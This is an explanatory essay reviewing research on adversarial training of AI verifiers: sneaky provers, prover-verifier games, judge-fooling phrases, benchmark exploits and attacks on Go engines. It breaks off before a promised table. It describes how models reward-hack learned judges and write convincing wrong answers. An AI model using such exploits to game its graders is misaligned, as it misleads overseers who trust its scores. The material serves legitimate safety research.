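# Whether adversarially trained verifiers become robust or only patch known exploits

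## What a verifier is, how it is attacked, and what would count as robust

A verifier is a model or program that scores whether a proposed answer is correct. AI developers use verifiers to grade more answers than people could read, and to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model repeatedly attempts problems and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. The model can therefore learn to produce any wrong answer that the verifier accepts. One response is adversarial training, in which developers train a second model to write wrong answers that the verifier accepts, retrain the verifier to reject them, and repeat. Researchers disagree about whether this makes the verifier hard to fool in general or only teaches it to reject the tricks used in its training.

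### Why developers train verifiers, and why verifiers err

A program can check some answers without a learned verifier, by comparing a number with an answer key or running code against tests. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) calls such checks exact in mathematics and code, and adds that nearly everywhere else the reward comes from a proxy such as a rubric or a learned judge. Answer keys are not always enough in mathematics either, because a proof has no final number to check and wrong reasoning can lead to a right number. For those reasons, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a language model to grade proofs at 0, 0.5 or 1, and used its grades as the reward for a proof-writing model.

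Even programs are not always exact verifiers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports an audit in which an attacker found a known-wrong software fix that passed the tests on 28.5% of the sampled tasks. Learned verifiers tend to be even more lenient. The survey also reports results on a standard set of 500 competition problems, where a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of the right ones, while a language model accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the right ones. The share of wrong answers that a verifier accepts is its false positive rate, and most of the dispute is about this rate.

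Learned verifiers err partly because they generalise from a limited number of graded examples. Reference solutions supply plenty of correct proofs but, as *ProofVerifier* (2026) points out, not the wrong proofs that a verifier must learn to reject. Training on verdicts alone also leaves the verifier's reasons unchecked. Shao and colleagues noticed that their verifier could get full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing the flaws, so they trained another model to check whether the stated flaws existed. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) suggests that its own trained judge improved mostly by spotting the style of bad proofs, such as missing justifications, and by becoming better calibrated. A verifier that relies on style is vulnerable to wrong answers that are written well.

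### A phrase that wins every time

Suppose a verifier grades 1,000 ordinary wrong answers and accepts two, a false positive rate of only 0.2%. Both contain a certain phrase, and the verifier accepts any answer that contains it. Now suppose we reward a prover, the model that writes the answers, only for wrong answers that the verifier accepts. This is called a sneaky prover, and it will learn to use the phrase every time.

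The size of the change follows from a standard formula, which *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) uses as its baseline. If training maximises reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for drifting from the starting model, the best policy multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the reward, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The odds that a wrong answer contains the phrase start at 2 to 998. With β at 0.1, the odds grow by a factor of e^10, about 22,000, and the phrase ends up in 97.8% of the prover's wrong answers. A smaller penalty brings the figure closer to 100%. The verifier itself is unchanged. Its false positive rate rose because the answers changed, so the rate depends on both the verifier and the source of the answers.

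Something close to this happened by accident in a training run described by Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. The model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (word fragments) because it had learned to write only the stock opening of a solution, which the judge kept accepting. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, created a controlled version by altering an accurate checker for arithmetic problems to accept any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "python", the model began writing code and making up the code's output. By Gupta and Joshi's figures, its true accuracy ended at 0.6%, against 85.6% with the accurate checker. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it in front of mostly sound working, and accuracy stalled at 64.3%.

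An exploit, a repeatable way of getting wrong answers accepted, does not always take over like this. The prover first has to produce it by chance. Egashira and colleagues drew 256 answers per training step, so a phrase found in 0.2% of answers would appear about once every two steps. In their runs, rare triggers that accompanied bad arithmetic became even rarer, because correct answers were also rewarded. A sneaky prover gets no reward for correct answers, so it should find exploits that ordinary training would miss.

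The number of problems an exploit works on also matters. Li and colleagues trained a very small model on 64 multiplication problems with a verifier that accepted one wrong answer per problem. When each problem had its own wrong answer, the share of rewarded answers that were wrong fell from about 13% to 2.5%, because training on the other 63 problems, where the verifier rejected that answer, made the model less likely to give it on any problem. When the verifier accepted the same wrong answer on all 64 problems, the share ended at 16%, a rise within the noise of ten runs, and at a higher learning rate it rose steeply in all ten. Two repairs that removed the same number of verifier errors led to true accuracies that differed by up to 38 percentage points. The number of exploits a defender has closed is therefore a poor measure of progress, since an exploit that works on every problem is more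 worrying than one that works on only a few.

### One round of adversarial training

The set-up goes back to Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, who paired a weak, trusted verifier with a stronger prover that argues for a given answer whether or not it is true. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, brought it to language models and grade-school mathematics. A round of their method goes as follows:

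1. They train the verifier on solutions with known correctness, drawn from the starting prover and the provers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers right and wrong.
2. They freeze the verifier and train one prover in two roles by reinforcement learning. In the helpful role it earns reward for solutions that are correct and convincing, and in the sneaky role for solutions that are incorrect and convincing.
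3. They stop when the sneaky role's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful role's right ones, and add the new solutions to the pool for the next verifier.

Each new verifier starts from the same initial weights, so any improvement over the last one comes from the data. In the phrase example, the pool now holds many wrong answers that contain the phrase, all labeled "wrong", and the retrained verifier learns to reject them.

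Those labels have to come from somewhere other than the verifier. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* for a verifier that never rejects a correct answer. The two accepted answers could be right in one world and wrong in another. If the verifier returns the same verdicts in both worlds, the prover collects the same rewards and the training records are identical. No method that reads only the record can then tell the worlds apart. Kirchner and colleagues avoid this problem by using problems with known answers. Shao and colleagues, whose proofs have no answer key, began with experts' grades. In their last two rounds, they replaced the experts with many runs of the verifier, plus the model that checks whether a stated flaw exists. That adds information beyond a single verdict, but an error shared by all the runs would enter the training data as a correct label.

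Program verifiers can go through the same cycle, with code edits in place of retraining. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) presents a loop in which one language model looks for an exploit, another rewrites the checking program to block it, and a third attempts the task honestly to confirm that a correct solution still passes.

### Soundness, completeness and patching

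The honest attempt is included because a verifier that rejects everything is impossible to fool. In the theory of interactive proofs, a verifier is complete if some prover can always convince it of a true answer, and sound if no prover can convince it of a false one. Kirchner and colleagues require soundness only against provers from the same model family as the helpful one. For every such prover and every problem, the verifier must give a wrong answer a score of 0. They do not expect a neural network to meet that standard, so they ask instead for a low false positive rate on wrong answers that an adversary finds with limited optimisation.

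Defenders can make a verifier accept fewer attacks by letting it reject more honest solutions. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, ran a similar loop on 102 command-line tasks. With all the checks on honest solutions switched off, the hardened verifiers let through somewhat fewer attacks by a model that could read their code (57.5% of attempts against 63.1%), but the same model's pass rate when it tried to solve the tasks honestly dropped from 91.2% to 71.2%.

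The 0.2% in the phrase example is an average over ordinary answers, whereas soundness covers every answer that any prover in the class could write. Retraining stops the phrase from working and may bring the average down to zero, but the next prover may still find another answer that fools the verifier.

Patching means that the verifier rejects the exploits it saw in training while new ones remain about as easy to find. Suppose the first sneaky prover needed 1,000 training steps to find the phrase. If the verifier is only being patched, each later prover should need roughly 1,000 steps to find another exploit, and the false positive rate should climb back towards 100% each time. If the verifier is becoming generally robust, the search should take longer, perhaps 3,000 steps and then 10,000, or later provers should find only exploits that work on a few problems. In both cases, the original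 phrase stops working. Many outcomes between these two are also possible. For example, a verifier could learn to ignore every stock phrase and still accept a wrong solution with an invented theorem in the middle.

Patching one exploit may not make a verifier robust, because a task often has several. Zhong and colleagues found that 323 of 1,968 agent tasks could be exploited, many of them in more than one way. On one task, models found three independent ways past the checks, so blocking any one of them would leave two.

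### Four tests

Researchers test hardened verifiers, those that have been through adversarial training, in ways that differ a great deal in strictness.

| Test | In the phrase example | What a pass shows | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of old attacks | Show the verifier the same answers that fooled it | The retraining took hold | Everything else, even light rewording |
| New attacks by the same method | Collect other stock phrases in the same way | The verifier learned a pattern, beyond the individual strings | Exploits that work by another mechanism |
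| Held-out attack family | Train on stock phrases, then try invented theorems | Some of the learning carries over between mechanisms | Families that nobody thought to hold out, and attackers who adjust to the new verifier |
| Fresh adversary against the frozen verifier | Train a new sneaky prover on the finished verifier's scores | This adversary failed on this budget | Stronger, better-informed or luckier adversaries |

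Replaying known exploits against a retrained verifier cannot show whether it has become robust or only patched those exploits, because it would pass in either case. Testing it on new attacks made by the same method rules out only the crudest memorising. Zhao and colleagues cut 20,000 model-written solutions down to their first sentence, labelled them wrong and retrained their judge on them. The judge then accepted almost none of ten test answers that were absent from the training data. All ten were empty of content, like most of the training examples, so the result is good evidence that the judge rejects empty answers but very little evidence that it would reject a wrong solution written out in full.

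Held-out families are hard to arrange. Zhong and colleagues tested their repaired programs with exploits that other teams had reported publicly. The exploits' success rate fell from 62% to 0% on KernelBench, a set of tasks about writing fast code for graphics chips, but only from 50% to 39% on the command-line tasks of Terminal Bench. The loop had no access to those reports, but it could have discovered the same exploits by itself. A clean test has to keep every exploit that uses the same mechanism out of training.

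A fresh adversary is the strictest of the four because it responds to the current verifier. Anil and colleagues proposed it because a verifier can score well during joint training without checking anything, by spotting the prover's "tell", a quirk that happens to accompany false claims. They froze the verifier and kept training the prover, and separately used a powerful optimiser to search for convincing messages directly. On two toy tasks, at least 99% of the claims that the verifier accepted were still true, while a verifier trained only with a cooperative prover accepted false claims freely. They added that false proofs that the verifier would accept might still exist but be hard to find. Kirchner and colleagues, who trained new sneaky provers against their finished verifiers, likewise call their attacks "far from complete". One working exploit disproves soundness, but a passed test is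 evidence only in proportion to the effort behind the attack. Even a modest effort can be enough to find an exploit. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), a simple search that tried 16 changes per step drove a frozen learned verifier's score to its ceiling within about 15 steps, while the true quality of the answers stayed low.

A verifier's robustness depends on what the attacker knows as well as how hard it tries. Zeng and colleagues tested the same hardened Terminal Bench verifiers under three conditions, using Claude Opus 5 as the attacker, a stronger model than the one used to harden them. The attacker succeeded in 5.2% of attempts when given a list of publicly documented exploits, 12.1% without hints, and 63.1% when it could read the verifier's code. Before hardening, each figure was near 70% or higher. A claim of robustness therefore needs a threat model, which states what the attacker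 may do, what it may know and what resources it may use.

### Three views and a further question

The most hopeful view is that repeated rounds of adversarial training make a verifier harder to fool in general. The main evidence for this view is checkability training, the method of Kirchner and colleagues. A second view is that training protects a verifier only against attacks it has already seen, as experience with Go engines suggests. A third is that training protects it only against attacks that the attack method used in training could have found, including those it never saw.

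All three concern how well a verifier withstands attempts to break it. A separate question is whether a verifier used for training needs worst-case robustness, that is, resistance to every input its threat model allows. It may be enough to withstand the answers that the model in training actually produces. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that met this weaker standard but not the worst-case one. Researchers retrained it on the exploits they had found, which prevented all eight collapses that the original judge's false positives had caused in training runs. A new search against the retrained judge still found exploits that it accepted between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

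## The view that repeated rounds make a verifier more robust: checkability training

The case for lasting robustness is that training data accumulates across rounds. Answers from earlier rounds stay in the training pool, which keeps the new verifier from forgetting old exploits, so the pool comes to contain wrong answers with many different faults. A verifier could learn a separate rule for each fault, such as rejecting a certain phrase. But as the faults multiply, the simplest rule that separates right answers from wrong ones may be to check the reasoning, and a verifier that does this will also reject new kinds of wrong answers.

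If repeated rounds make a verifier more robust, each new adversary should need more training than the last to find an exploit. Kirchner and colleagues observed this with checkability training, and their experiments are still the best evidence for the view. The reasoning behind the method comes from the game that Anil and colleagues devised.

### Why the verifier has to commit first

Anil and colleagues studied yes-or-no questions. The prover sees the question and sends a message to the verifier, which then gives a probability p that the answer is yes. The verifier's loss is −log p if the answer is yes and −log(1 − p) if it is no. The prover always argues for yes, so its loss is −log p in both cases. When the answer is yes, the players' interests align, so the prover does best by sending usable evidence. When the answer is no, the prover gains only by deceiving the verifier.

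The outcome depends on who chooses a strategy first. If the prover chooses first and the verifier adapts to it, the prover does best by sending messages that carry no information, because any informative message would help the verifier spot the cases where the answer is no. If the verifier chooses first, before it sees the question, and the prover responds as well as it can, the verifier has to pick a strategy that no prover can exploit. A stable outcome of this second game is called a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium. Anil and colleagues proved that, if a complete and sound strategy exists for the problem, reaching this equilibrium is equivalent to finding one. Checkability training imitates this order of play by freezing a verifier and then training a prover against it.

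Their experiments used an approximation that took less compute, in which the two players took turns to update, so they needed the stress test on a frozen verifier to check that the result was sound. They ran it on two small tasks. In the first, the verifier had to work out a hidden bit from the prover's message, which was one of 16 symbols. The prover could not send the symbol "1" when the bit was 0, so receiving that symbol proved that the bit was 1. In the second, the verifier had to decide whether a 10-by-10 image contained a blue plus sign or a red one. It could look at only part of the image and relied on the prover to tell it where to look.

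| Task | Attack on the frozen verifier | Precision after training in the game | Precision after training with a cooperative prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden bit | Further training of the prover | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Hidden bit | Direct optimisation of messages | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Blue plus | Further training of the prover | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Blue plus | Direct optimisation of messages | 0.99 | 0.0 |

Recall, the share of true claims that the verifier accepts, was 1.0 in every case. Anil and colleagues call the other figure both precision and specificity, and the zeros fit specificity, the share of false claims that the verifier rejects. They cannot be precision in the usual sense, the share of accepted claims that are true, because a verifier that accepts everything has a precision of 0.5 on balanced data. The verifiers trained with a cooperative prover accepted every false claim, and those trained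 in the game accepted at most about 1% of them.

In the image task, the game-trained verifier checked the location that the prover sent. When the image had no blue plus, the prover sent the location of the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier rejected it. The hopeful view predicts this behaviour, but the tasks made it easy to learn, because each had a simple rule for the verifier to find that no prover could get round. For the image task, Anil and colleagues also reported the best of four runs, at the checkpoint where the frozen verifier did best against optimised messages, because its performance fluctuated throughout training. Their result shows that the game can produce a sound verifier, but it is weaker evidence that the verifier stays sound as training continues.

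### Checkability training on grade-school mathematics

Kirchner and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family and labelled each solution with a program that compared its final number with the known answer. They trained provers on one half of the problems and verifiers on the other. An attacker's problems were therefore always new to the verifier, so the verifier could not resist the attack by having memorized the right answers.

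Each verifier starts from the same weights and gets the same amount of training, with the same number of solutions per problem, so extra training cannot explain why a later verifier might be harder to fool.

The verifier gives each solution a score V, which can be any number. It is trained on pairs of solutions to the same problem, one right and one wrong, to raise the probability σ(V_right − V_wrong) that it ranks them correctly, where σ is the logistic function. If the right solution scores 2 points higher, that probability is 88%. A small penalty on V² keeps the scores centred on zero. Since only differences matter, the score has no natural pass mark, and Kirchner and colleagues judge an attack by whether wrong solutions score as high as the helpful prover's right ones.

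Kirchner and colleagues tried three rewards for the prover, whose prompt tells it which of its two roles to play:

- The *relative reward* (in their terms, signed relative convincingness) first subtracts the average score of the solutions that the prover wrote for the same problem in the same role. A solution above the average earns its lead if it suits the role and loses the same amount if it does not. Every other solution gets −1.
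- The *gated reward* (correctness-gated convincingness) is the verifier's score if the solution suits the role, and −2 otherwise.
- The *score-only reward*, which they call goodharting, is the verifier's score whether the solution is right or wrong. It does away with the two roles.

Suppose a sneaky prover writes four solutions to one problem, with an average score of 0. It would earn the following:

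| Solution | Verifier's score | Relative reward | Gated reward | Score-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Right | 1 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| Wrong | −1.5 | −1 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Right | −1.5 | −1 | −2 | −1.5 |

With the gated reward, a wrong solution scores higher than a right one even when it is unconvincing, so the prover first learns to be wrong and only later to be convincing. The relative reward removes this advantage for unconvincing wrong solutions, so the prover has to stay convincing from the start. The choice of reward made a large difference, and the main results come from the relative reward.

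### What the equilibrium theorem assumes

Kirchner and colleagues extended the equilibrium result from yes-or-no questions to problems with many possible answers. They prove (Theorem 1) that a verifier and a helpful prover are complete and sound exactly when they belong to a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium. If the verifier gives some wrong solution a score above 0, the sneaky prover can get a higher reward by switching to that solution, so the players are not at an equilibrium. Conversely, if the verifier gives every wrong solution 0 and fully accepts the helpful prover's solutions, which are all correct, then the verifier has the lowest possible loss and neither prover can gain by changing.

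The theorem assumes that a prover can be any function from problems to solutions. Such a prover can produce every possible solution, including ones that no training run would find, so if it cannot fool the verifier, no solution can. Language models can represent only some of these functions, and training reaches fewer still. A sneaky prover trained in practice may therefore stop improving either because no exploits remain or because it cannot find them, and its failure looks the same in both cases.

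The argument also assumes that the verifiers training could choose include one that makes no errors. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) prove a similar theorem and say explicitly that the verifier they have in mind is a perfect classifier. The dispute is over whether training can get close to one. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee finding the equilibrium efficiently, and they aim for an approximate, local one.

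The match between equilibrium and soundness also depends on the details of the game. The result of Anil and colleagues covers provers that always send the same message for the same input, and it places a similar restriction on the verifier. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, relaxed both restrictions and found a problem for which a reliable strategy exists, but an equilibrium need not be reliable and a reliable strategy need not be an equilibrium. They restored the match by scoring both players on the worst problem they face instead of the average over problems. Checkability training minimises an average, so a verifier can do well in it while failing badly on a few problems.

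### Attacks by separately trained provers

The theorem gives little reason to expect robustness in practice, so the case rests on the experiments. In the main training run, the sneaky prover needed more steps with each round to write wrong solutions that scored as high as the helpful prover's right ones. This alone is weak evidence of robustness, because the two roles shared weights, and training the helpful role could have held the sneaky role back.

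Kirchner and colleagues therefore trained new provers only on the sneaky task. They trained these attackers against verifiers from five rounds, numbered from 0, using each of the three rewards in turn, and counted the training steps until the attack succeeded. An attack with the relative or gated reward counted as successful when 95% of the attacker's solutions were wrong and the wrong ones scored as high on average as the helpful prover's right ones. An attack with the score-only reward counted as successful when the attacker's accuracy fell below 20%.

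All three kinds of attacker needed more steps to exploit verifiers from later rounds, and larger verifiers, measured by pretraining compute as a fraction of the prover's, took longer to exploit. When the verifier had 10^-2 of the prover's compute, no attacker found an exploit within 8,000 steps in any round after round 0. At 10^-3, the attackers with the relative and score-only rewards could still exploit the verifier until round 4.

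The later verifiers took longer to fool than the early ones, and the attackers included two whose rewards had not been used to harden these verifiers. If each round had only patched the exploits found in it, the later verifiers should have been fooled about as quickly as the early ones. The result is good evidence that, for attackers of this kind, the training did more than patch known exploits.

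However, the measure counts an attack as a success only when the wrong solutions are convincing on average. A prover that completely fooled the verifier on a third of the problems but not at all on the rest would probably not count as a success, though anyone relying on the verifier would want to know about it. Because of the 8,000-step limit, the measure also doesn't show how much longer the larger verifiers would have lasted.

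A more serious limitation is that all the attackers came from the same model family and worked on the same type of problem. Such attackers probably tend to find the same exploits. Several rounds of training could then patch the exploits this family finds easily, and the number of steps would rise even if a different model could still break the verifier quickly. Kirchner and colleagues ask for soundness only within that family, but they say a fuller evaluation would add standard attacks from the wider literature, including ones that use the verifier's weights.

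### What the later exploits looked like

The wrong solutions that still fooled the verifier changed over the rounds, and the hopeful view can claim some support from the change. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary of the same work, gives two examples from one problem. Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Aliya is 3. The right answer is 45. In round 1, the sneaky prover set the problem up correctly but claimed that 5 times 9 is 36. In round 3, its arithmetic was correct, but it made Shawna five times as old as Aliya and got 75. A verifier can catch the first mistake without reading the problem, but must compare the solution with the problem to catch the second.

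Kirchner and colleagues looked for the same trend more systematically by having GPT-4 rate small portions of the sneaky solutions. The lowest-rated portion stayed very poor in every round, while the average rating rose. The solutions still contained a real flaw, but more of the surrounding text was sound.

A verifier that only patched known exploits would still force the prover to change its exploit each round, so how the exploits change is more informative than whether they change. If the verifier had merely learned to avoid a series of unrelated quirks, there would be no particular reason for the remaining exploits to become subtler, as judged by another model or by people.

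The evidence about people is weak. In a pilot study, human judges under time pressure became less accurate on sneaky solutions from later rounds, but there were only ten judges, and they saw the rounds in order over about a month. Kirchner and colleagues warn that learning or fatigue may have affected the result. In their much larger main study, with 75 judges and 15,983 judgments, people became faster and more accurate at checking the *helpful* prover's solutions. This is useful evidence about how clearly the prover writes, but it does not measure how hard the verifier is to fool.

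For each problem, they also took equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from the helpful prover, up to 2,560 in all, and checked whether the verifier gave a right one the highest score. It did so more often in later rounds. Choosing the best of many solutions can expose a verifier's errors without any training of the prover, so the result broadens the evidence a little. But each verifier judged solutions from its own round's prover, and those provers had learned to write more clearly, so some of the improvement may have come from solutions that were easier to judge.

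### How much depended on the set-up

Robustness did not rise under every version of the method. When Kirchner and colleagues trained with the gated reward, the number of steps the sneaky prover needed fell between rounds 1 and 3 and rose again only from round 5. They suspect that the two roles had drifted into different styles. To check, they trained a very small classifier to guess which role had written a solution. With the relative reward, the classifier was almost perfect by the end of the first round but close to guessing in the last, whereas with the gated reward the roles remained easy to tell apart throughout. Nearly all the sneaky solutions were wrong and most of the helpful ones were right, so a verifier could score well in training by recognising the sneaky style, without learning anything about mathematical errors.

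Over successive rounds of hardening with the score-only reward, provers generally took longer to raise the verifier's score at the expense of accuracy, and mid-sized verifiers eventually withstood this attack for the full 8,000 steps. This protection did not reliably carry over to attackers with the relative and gated rewards. Those attackers differed only in their reward, with the same model family, problems and verifier scores, but robustness against them sometimes rose over the rounds and sometimes did not.

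The verifier's size mattered too. The method worked similarly for verifiers with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the prover's solutions degenerated. When the verifier was the same size as the prover, it did not become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suggest this may be because a sneaky prover very similar to the verifier can more easily predict its mistakes, but they do not rule out poorly chosen training settings. If this explanation is right, the method is of little use for training a model to verify the work of models its own size.

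Kirchner and colleagues tuned the share of training data that came from each earlier round, choosing it by whether robustness rose during training. The upward trend at 10^-3, the size they tuned, is therefore partly a product of selection. They reused the same mixture for the other sizes without further tuning, so the result at 10^-2 is more trustworthy as well as stronger. They also reused it for the gated reward, whose poor results may be partly due to a mixture chosen for a different reward.

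### Later studies

Kim and Lee have come closest to a replication. Their main aim was to avoid the loss of accuracy that checkability training causes. In the original experiments, the prover solved about 60% of the problems, against 80% for one trained only to be correct. Kim and Lee divided the work between two models. A solver learns to get the right answer, and a translator rewrites the solver's solution so that a weaker verifier can check it. The faithful translator must keep the solver's answer, while the sneaky translator must argue for a wrong one and is given the correct answer so that it can avoid it. They used small open models, with a 7-billion-parameter translator and a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier.

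The division of labour preserved accuracy, with the whole system scoring 56.9% and the solver alone 57.0%. The sneaky translator also needed more steps to find convincing wrong solutions in its second round than in its first, which agrees with the earlier finding. But Kim and Lee plot only the first two of their eight rounds, so the published support for a rising trend is a single comparison. They also did not train separate attackers against the finished verifiers.

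Kim and Lee also repeated the original method on the same open models. They stopped in round 4, when the sneaky prover had failed to match the helpful prover's scores after eight passes through the data. The verifier may have become too hard to fool, or the sneaky prover may have been too weak. The helpful prover solved only 22.3% of the test problems, and training had been so slow that they rescaled the reward and gave the sneaky prover the correct answers.

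One of the paper's sample problems raises a different doubt. The task is to find how many books a library lent over two days, given that it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. The answer is 168. In round 8, the faithful translator works out 42 and 126, then states 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator works out the same numbers but states 126. Because the working is identical, a verifier could not tell which solution is right by checking the steps. It would have to add the numbers itself or rely on differences in style. This is only one example, but it comes from the end of training, when the faithful translator's solutions should have been easiest to check.

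Hammond and Adam-Day had already tried the general approach on a different task, in which GPT-4o-mini had to decide whether a program met its specification while GPT-4o argued for a verdict. Half the programs contained a small bug. Over eight rounds, they retrained both models from scratch on the transcripts of all earlier rounds, as in checkability training. Every version of the game they tried produced a more accurate verifier than training the verifier alone, with gains of around 11% for the best. In most versions, there were also fewer programs that the verifier got wrong in all ten attempts. That is a step towards measuring the worst case, but the finished verifier faced only the provers from training, not a new adversary.

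A verifier trained without an adversary can be very easy to exploit. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a fine-tuned mathematics verifier became increasingly vulnerable over a reinforcement learning run, as the model in training learned to earn reward with gibberish or empty symbols. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) uses an adversary to train a process reward model, a verifier that scores each step of a solution. The adversary is a generator that takes a correct step and tries to corrupt it. It earns +1 if the step is now wrong and the reward model accepts it, 0 if the reward model catches the error, and −1 if the step is still correct. The reward model trains on equal numbers of correct steps and corrupted steps, with the corrupted ones drawn from the current generator and its earlier versions.

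Juneja and colleagues measured success by how well the reward model guided other models to correct solutions. Across four models and five mathematics benchmarks, the accuracy scores they list are on average 2.3 percentage points higher than with the best rival reward model trained without such an adversary, although they give the gain as 3.4 points. On science problems, which were not in the training data, all four models gained between 1.2 and 1.7 points over the same rival. They also used the reward model to train a 12-billion-parameter model, whose accuracy on a standard set of 500 competition problems rose from 76.8% to 86.8%, compared with 83.0% when trained with the rival. These gains suggest that the reward model learned something about faulty reasoning in general. They do not show how it would perform against a new adversary, because the models it guided were used to solve the problems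 and were not rewarded for errors it missed.

In the mistakes that the reward model still missed, the solver used a real theorem without meeting its conditions. In one case, a solver applied a test for alternating series to a series whose terms did not alternate. In another, it used Jensen's inequality, a theorem about concave and convex functions, outside the region where the function was concave. Juneja and colleagues suspect that their generator, a model with 8 billion parameters, struggled to write errors of this kind. If so, the reward model would have had few chances to learn to catch them.

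## The view that training only closes the attacks already seen: Go engines

The errors that Juneja and colleagues' reward model still missed fit a less hopeful view, that adversarial training teaches a model the particular attacks it meets and little else. A large network has room for many narrow corrections, and training does not penalise it for adding another, so it may not learn to check the reasoning even if that becomes the simplest rule as the faults in the training pool multiply. The best evidence that this happens comes from Go, where researchers hardened superhuman programs against a known attack and then beat them with new versions of it.

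Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) chose Go for *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* because it ought to be an easy game in which to make a system robust. The best programs play far better than any human, so a general lack of skill cannot explain their failures. An attacker can only pass or place a stone on one of at most 361 points. The rules settle who has won, so the training data contains no wrong labels. The attack was also well understood, and a human can teach a novice to defend against it.

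### The cyclic attack

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. A connected group of stones survives as long as it touches an empty point, and the opponent captures it by filling the last such point. In the cyclic attack, the adversary lures the program into forming a ring around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. The program could have saved the ring by capturing the small group first, as human amateurs do almost every time.

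Wang, Gleave and colleagues discovered the attack by training an adversary against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). KataGo's neural network suggests moves for a position and estimates the chance of winning. The program then searches through possible continuations. Search is measured in visits, each of which follows one line of play and evaluates the position it leads to. KataGo becomes superhuman at roughly 64 to 128 visits per move, depending on the network.

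The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position, which let it predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the weights. It began with random play, so it first faced early, weak versions of KataGo. As it won more often, it faced stronger versions and more search.

This procedure first produced a different exploit, which made KataGo pass too early and lose on points. Wang and colleagues blocked it with a hand-written rule about when KataGo may pass, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. When they repeated the training against the patched program, the adversary learned the cyclic attack.

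The new adversary won 97.3% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. When KataGo used 10 million visits, which take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Yet the adversary plays Go badly, and human amateurs beat it. For most of a typical game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before it lost the ring. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from the game records and, without a computer's help, beat a top-ranked program in more than 90% of games.

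### Training on positions from the attack

KataGo learns by playing against itself. In December 2022, its developer, David Wu, began starting a small share of these games from hand-written positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. The share grew from 0.08% to a few tenths of a percent as players found other kinds of cyclic attack.

The training worked against the original adversary, which never beat the December 2023 network. Tseng and colleagues then fine-tuned the adversary against that network, and its win rate rose to 92% with a slight variant of the old strategy. More search helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536.

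They also trained a second adversary, starting from an early version of the original that had not yet learned to exploit rings. It learned a new exploit, the "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. KataGo then needs to capture a stone back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the move, so a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed lost survives. This adversary won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, but its win rate fell sharply above about 1,000 visits.

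In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the fine-tuned cyclic adversary's win rate had dropped from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the gift adversary's had dropped from 91% to 0% at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic adversary, which built a larger, oblong ring. It won 75% of games against the May network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

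This sequence comes close to pure patching. The larger-ring adversary took 293 GPU-days of fine-tuning (days of work on one V100 graphics chip), while the previous cyclic adversary took 1,098 from the same starting point. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the earlier run was slow because of its long training schedule and bad luck, so the difference does not show that KataGo had become easier to exploit. But there is no sign that the February update made the next exploit harder to find. The larger-ring attack also won 35% of games against the December network at 65,536 visits, so the exploit was available before the update, and training on the other attacks did not remove it.

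### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's examples came from only a few attacks, so Tseng and colleagues also tried training a defender and an adversary in alternation. They began with the undefended KataGo network of 2022 and the original cyclic adversary. In each round, they trained the defender until its win rate against the latest adversary levelled off, then trained the adversary against the new defender. The defender played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general skill.

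After nine rounds, the researchers played every adversary against every defender. With at least 16 visits, a defender could usually beat the adversary it had trained against and all earlier ones. Its training data still included games from every previous round, which probably helped. But each new adversary could usually beat the earlier defenders and, at least at low visit counts, the current one. The defenders also rarely won every game against the attacks they had trained on. Even at 256 visits, they occasionally lost to an adversary whose general play was very weak.

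Tseng and colleagues used the ninth adversary to test the ninth defender and trained no defender against it. They also trained two more adversaries that had no access to the earlier defenders. The "atari" adversary started from the same early version as the gift adversary, and the "stall" adversary started from the original cyclic adversary. Both found new variants of the cyclic attack.

The table gives the attackers' win rates. The last column compares the total compute used to train the attacker, including the model it started from, with the total used for the defender.

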